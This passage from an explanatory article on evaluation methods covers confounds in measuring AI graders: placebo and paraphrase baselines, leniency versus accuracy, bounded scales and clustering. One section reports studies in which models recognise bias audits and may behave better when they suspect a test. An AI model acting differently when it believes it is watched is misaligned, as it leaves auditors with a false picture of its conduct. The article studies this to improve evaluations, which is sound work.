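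Team A's replay avoids the problem because each task appears with and without the field. The company still has to pick the 1,000 tasks at random. If it picked only those that had led to complaints, it would get many close calls, and the 5 points would probably be too high for ordinary tasks.

### What in the field moved the grader

The company then replays the same tasks with two other versions of the field. One contains a placebo text of similar length about where the files are stored. The other contains a source-free assertion, which states each verdict without mentioning any reviewers.

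| Contents of the field | Pass rate | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| No field | 65% | |
| Placebo text | 66% | +1 |
| Verdict without a source | 69% | +3 |
| Verdict with the reviewers named as its source | 70% | +1 |

Of the 5 points, 1 comes from having extra text, 3 come from the asserted verdict and 1 comes from the social source.

The last step is the least certain. For replayed tasks, the standard error of a net change is approximately

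√(number of changed verdicts) ÷ number of tasks

Removing the whole field changes 110 verdicts, so the standard error is √110 ÷ 1,000, or about 1 percentage point, and the 95% interval for the 5-point effect runs from about 3 to 7. Sending an identical prompt again changes 40 verdicts. If adding the source changes no more than that, the standard error for the last step is 0.6 points and the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2. Because this interval includes zero, the company can't yet say that the reviewers affect the grader, though the field clearly does. With 4,000 tasks, the margin of error for the last step would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.6.

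Vohra and Ravikiran show how to check in advance which effects a study can detect. They added artificial disparities to their triage data and ran the usual analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 positions in the ranking as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence against a disparity of that size.

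### Paraphrases as a baseline

The placebo text controls for extra words, but changing words already in a prompt can also change a verdict. In the medical cases mentioned at the start, a paraphrase changed about as many answers (14.1%) as swapping the patient's gender did (14.9%). Yang and colleagues explain that every edit changes both the fact of interest and the wording that expresses it.

A fair paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues therefore measured what share of the text each edit changed and had a model paraphrase a similar share. They revisited an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant against the new baseline, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% level. But they still found a small but clear gender bias when models guessed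 people's occupations from short biographies.

Other findings have shrunk in the same way. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined the claim that AI judges prefer their own answers. With a baseline for how uncertain judges are about questions they got wrong, only 51% of the initial findings remained significant. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) studied AI models that check information AI systems have extracted from texts. The effect of identity cues exceeded the raters' own retest noise for three of the five systems, but not clearly for Claude and Codex.

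Repeating the same prompt can't replace testing a paraphrase, because the two measure different kinds of reliability. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which is stability when the same test is repeated, from parallel-forms reliability, which is stability across versions with the same meaning. A judge that always picks its most likely answer can have perfect test-retest reliability but poor parallel-forms reliability. Lin cites an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's preferences.

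The 40 verdicts that change on an identical prompt are therefore only a lower limit for the company's baseline. Suppose rewording the task description changed 100 verdicts, 50 in each direction. The 110 changes after removing the field would then be close to the number that rewording alone produces. But a net loss of 50 passes would still need an explanation, because the rewording produced no net change.

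### Net shift, flips and accuracy

Of the 110 verdicts that change when the field disappears, 80 go from pass to fail and 30 from fail to pass. The net result is 50 fewer passes, a drop of 5 percentage points in the pass rate. This net figure is the right one for anyone who uses the pass rate, for instance to compare team A's agents with a competitor's.

A developer waiting for a verdict on one task cares more about how many verdicts change than about the pass rate. Subtracting the 40 changes that happen on an identical prompt leaves an excess of 7 points. That excess could be just as large if the pass rate stayed the same.

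Neither figure shows whether the grader got better. To find that out, the company needs to know which tasks deserved a pass. Suppose 620 of the 1,000 did.

| Number of tasks | With the field | Without the field | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work that passes | 560 | 545 | −15 |
| Bad work that passes | 140 | 105 | −35 |
| Good work that fails | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Bad work that fails | 240 | 275 | +35 |

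Of the 110 changed verdicts, 65 become right and 45 become wrong, so removing the field raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. The field had made the grader too generous. The accuracy gain is less certain than the shift in the pass rate, even though both rest on the same 110 verdicts. A 65-to-45 split could be luck (p ≈ 0.06), but the 80-to-30 split behind the pass-rate shift is very unlikely to be.

The extra accuracy might not help the company. Without the field, the grader wrongly passes 35 fewer tasks but wrongly fails 15 more. If wrongly failing good work harms the company more than 35 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.3 times as much as wrongly passing bad work, the company was better off with the field.

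Real judges can also vary widely in leniency while their accuracy barely changes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models the correct answers to difficult questions and had them mark 600 responses, using different prompts and amounts of reasoning. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely depended much on the set-up. Leniency, defined as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it passed a wrong answer, fell by 28.9 points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models.

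The 28.9-point difference amounts to only about six answers, because a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes roughly 21 mistakes on 600 answers. That accuracy may also be slightly overstated. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the verdict shared by at least 90% of their judges as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would have counted as correct.

Average scores and pass rates can also rank models differently. In the experiment with invented earlier scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the average score fell more for Llama 3.2 3B (0.25 points) than for Gemma 2 9B (0.07 points), but the pass rate fell less for Llama (3 percentage points) than for Gemma (6 percentage points). A small drop in scores turns more passes into fails when many scores are just above the pass mark.

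### Whether the grader notices the test

A model that detects an audit may behave better than usual. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them as tied every time. Audit detection could explain this result, but the models also ranked the applications as tied every time when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. The ties may just mean that otherwise identical applications deserve the same rank.

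The models recognised these tests. When asked to describe the request's purpose in their own words, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they chose that answer 100% of the time on a multiple-choice question. Vohra and Ravikiran then hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models now mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of their own descriptions, but still chose that option 70% of the time when it was offered. They also chose it 74% of the time for requests that contained no racial comparison, so the multiple-choice question evidently prompted the answer. The 2% is more believable, though it may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

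Team A's grader has less reason to suspect a test, because it sees one real task at a time and never two versions side by side. The altered fields could still make it suspicious, since a verdict with no source looks stranger than one from two named colleagues. Suppose the grader suspects a test in 3% of prompts with the full field and 30% of prompts with the source-free verdict, and ignores the field whenever it does. That would shrink the measured effect of the source-free verdict, and the company would wrongly attribute the extra difference to the social source. The company can check for this by asking the grader, in a separate session and without suggesting answers, what each kind of prompt was for.

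### Pass rates near 0 or 100%

Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount, but the same amount on one scale is often not the same on another. A pass rate of 97% can't rise by 5 points. Statisticians therefore often measure changes in logits, the logarithm of the odds:

logit = ln[pass rate ÷ (1 − pass rate)]

Suppose a new version of a grader is one logit more lenient for everybody. This multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7.

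| | Old version | New version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 50% | 73% | +23 |
| Second team | 90% | 96% | +6 |

The gap changes by 17 points even though the grader treats both teams alike. If the second team had lost a field showing reviewers' verdicts on the same day, the company would have attributed the whole change to the loss of that field.

In the original example, the problem is small because both teams are near the middle of the scale. Team B's fall from 60% to 57% is 0.12 logits. The same fall in logits would have taken team A from 70% to 67.3%, rather than to 67%, so the estimated effect of the field rises from 9 to 9.3 points. When the two scales disagree more than this, a before-and-after comparison can't show which is right. If the groups start at different levels and their rates change, parallel trends hold in both points and logits only when the two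 changes mirror each other around 50%, as when one team goes from 40% to 50% and the other from 50% to 60%.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, examine a related flaw in audits of whether models treat combinations of identities, such as Muslim women, differently from what each identity alone would predict. The quantity they calculate is essentially a difference-in-differences:

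interaction = both identities − first only − second only + neither

They created 150 data sets in which no combination had any special effect, each with 738 combinations to test. On continuous answers, their method raised an average of 0.09 false alarms per data set. On answers rounded to whole numbers, it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the data sets, although it was designed to keep that figure to at most 5%. Every other published method they tried raised at least one false alarm in 73% or more.

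Rounding can make two effects that simply add together look like an interaction. Suppose a model's underlying score for a person is 3.0 and each of two identities adds 0.3. A person with only one of them gets 3.3, which rounds to 3, but a person with both gets 3.6, which rounds to 4. On the rounded scale, the identities seem to reinforce each other. The same thing can happen with pass rates, because a pass mark is an even coarser kind of rounding.

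A judge can also create its own floor by avoiding the lowest score. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to become attached to them, used two judges and subtracted the scores for ordinary control conversations from those for the test conversations. One judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.29, while the other averaged 1.21 because it hardly ever gave a zero. With the second judge, the effects for two Claude models became negative because their control scores, which were low under the first judge, had the most room to rise. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the effects.

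Several statistical models deal with such scales. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) assumes that an experimental condition multiplies the odds of exceeding a score by the same factor, whatever the score. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, allows for answers at either end of the scale that may hide stronger opinions, and found no sign that this had concealed an effect. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model that doesn't assume equal distances between neighbouring scores. It warns that plain averages can reverse an effect and that more data won't correct this. Each model makes its own assumption about how the scale works, so a simpler test is a useful check on the result.

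A judge that already gives a text nearly 5 out of 5 has little room to score it higher, so random changes alone could push its scores down. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked only at the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average between 3.0 and 4.5. The invented earlier scores still lowered the average in 50 of them, and the overall drop was 0.23 points, so this ceiling effect can't be the main explanation.

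### Two teams and thousands of tasks

If each team had 10,000 tasks in each period, the usual formula would give the 9-point estimate a standard error of about 1 point. That is far too small, because the formula treats every task as separate evidence. All of team A's tasks share the same developers, agents and customers, so one engineer's departure could lower the pass rate on thousands of them.

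Suppose events of this kind change a team's pass rate between two periods with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two teams' changes would then have a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, however many tasks they completed, and the 95% interval for the 9 points would run from about 1 to 17. The company can't calculate that interval from its data, because it would need to know the 3-point standard deviation. Team B is its only example of how a team changes without the event, and one example can't show how much such changes vary.

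The standard remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which means counting related observations as a group. With two teams, this wrongly gives a standard error of zero, which software may print as an extremely significant result. The regression has four coefficients for four averages, so it fits each average perfectly and the errors within each team add up to zero. The clustered formula calculates the standard error from these sums. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), a study of ICLR reviews, also had standard errors of 0.0000, but because two parts of its model overlapped completely.

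That study also used a better way to find out what chance can produce. It re-ran its analysis with forty random word lists in place of the features it was studying, and with the years shuffled thirty times. The company could similarly pretend that the field vanished in various earlier months and see how often the gap changed by 9 points. Adding more teams would also help. With only one other team, the affected team has a 1-in-2 chance of showing the larger fall even if the field does nothing, but with 19 others, its chance of showing the largest fall is 1 in 20.

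Replay has a milder version of this problem. If the 1,000 tasks come from 50 projects with 20 tasks each, the grader may react similarly to all tasks in a project. If these reactions have a correlation of 0.1, each project's 20 tasks carry about as much information as 7 independent ones, according to the formula for related reviewers. The interval for the 5-point effect then widens from 3–7 points to about 1.5–8.5 points. This is still much more informative than the comparison of two teams, and the company can estimate the correlation from its own data.

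### Football and AI forms of each confound

| Confound | In football | With an AI judge | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A referee might judge the same tackle differently on another day | The verdict changes on an identical prompt | Send the same prompt again |
| Added text | Any loud noise may unsettle a referee | Any edit may change a verdict | Placebo text, or a paraphrase that changes as many words |
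| Information in the cue | A roar may be a clue that there was a foul | The earlier verdict may be correct | Source-free assertion, with right and wrong verdicts |
| Changed work | Players may tackle differently in silence | Developers or agents may submit different work | Replay old tasks, and check the quality of new ones without the judge |
| Other events | Five substitutions, summer heat | A new model version, harder tasks | A comparison group, recorded versions, a fixed set of old tasks |
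| Selection into exposure | Leagues close grounds after crowd trouble | Reviewers comment on suspicious tasks | Assign the cue at random, or compare verdicts on the same task |
| Recognition | Basketball referees learn that researchers are counting their calls | The judge recognises an audit | Use stored tasks, and ask an open question about the prompt's purpose |
| Bounded scale | A team with few cards has few to lose | Pass rates are close to 0 or 100% | Repeat the analysis in logits and on mid-range items |
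| Clustering | Many matches share a referee or a league | Thousands of tasks come from two teams | Add teams, and count teams or projects instead of tasks |
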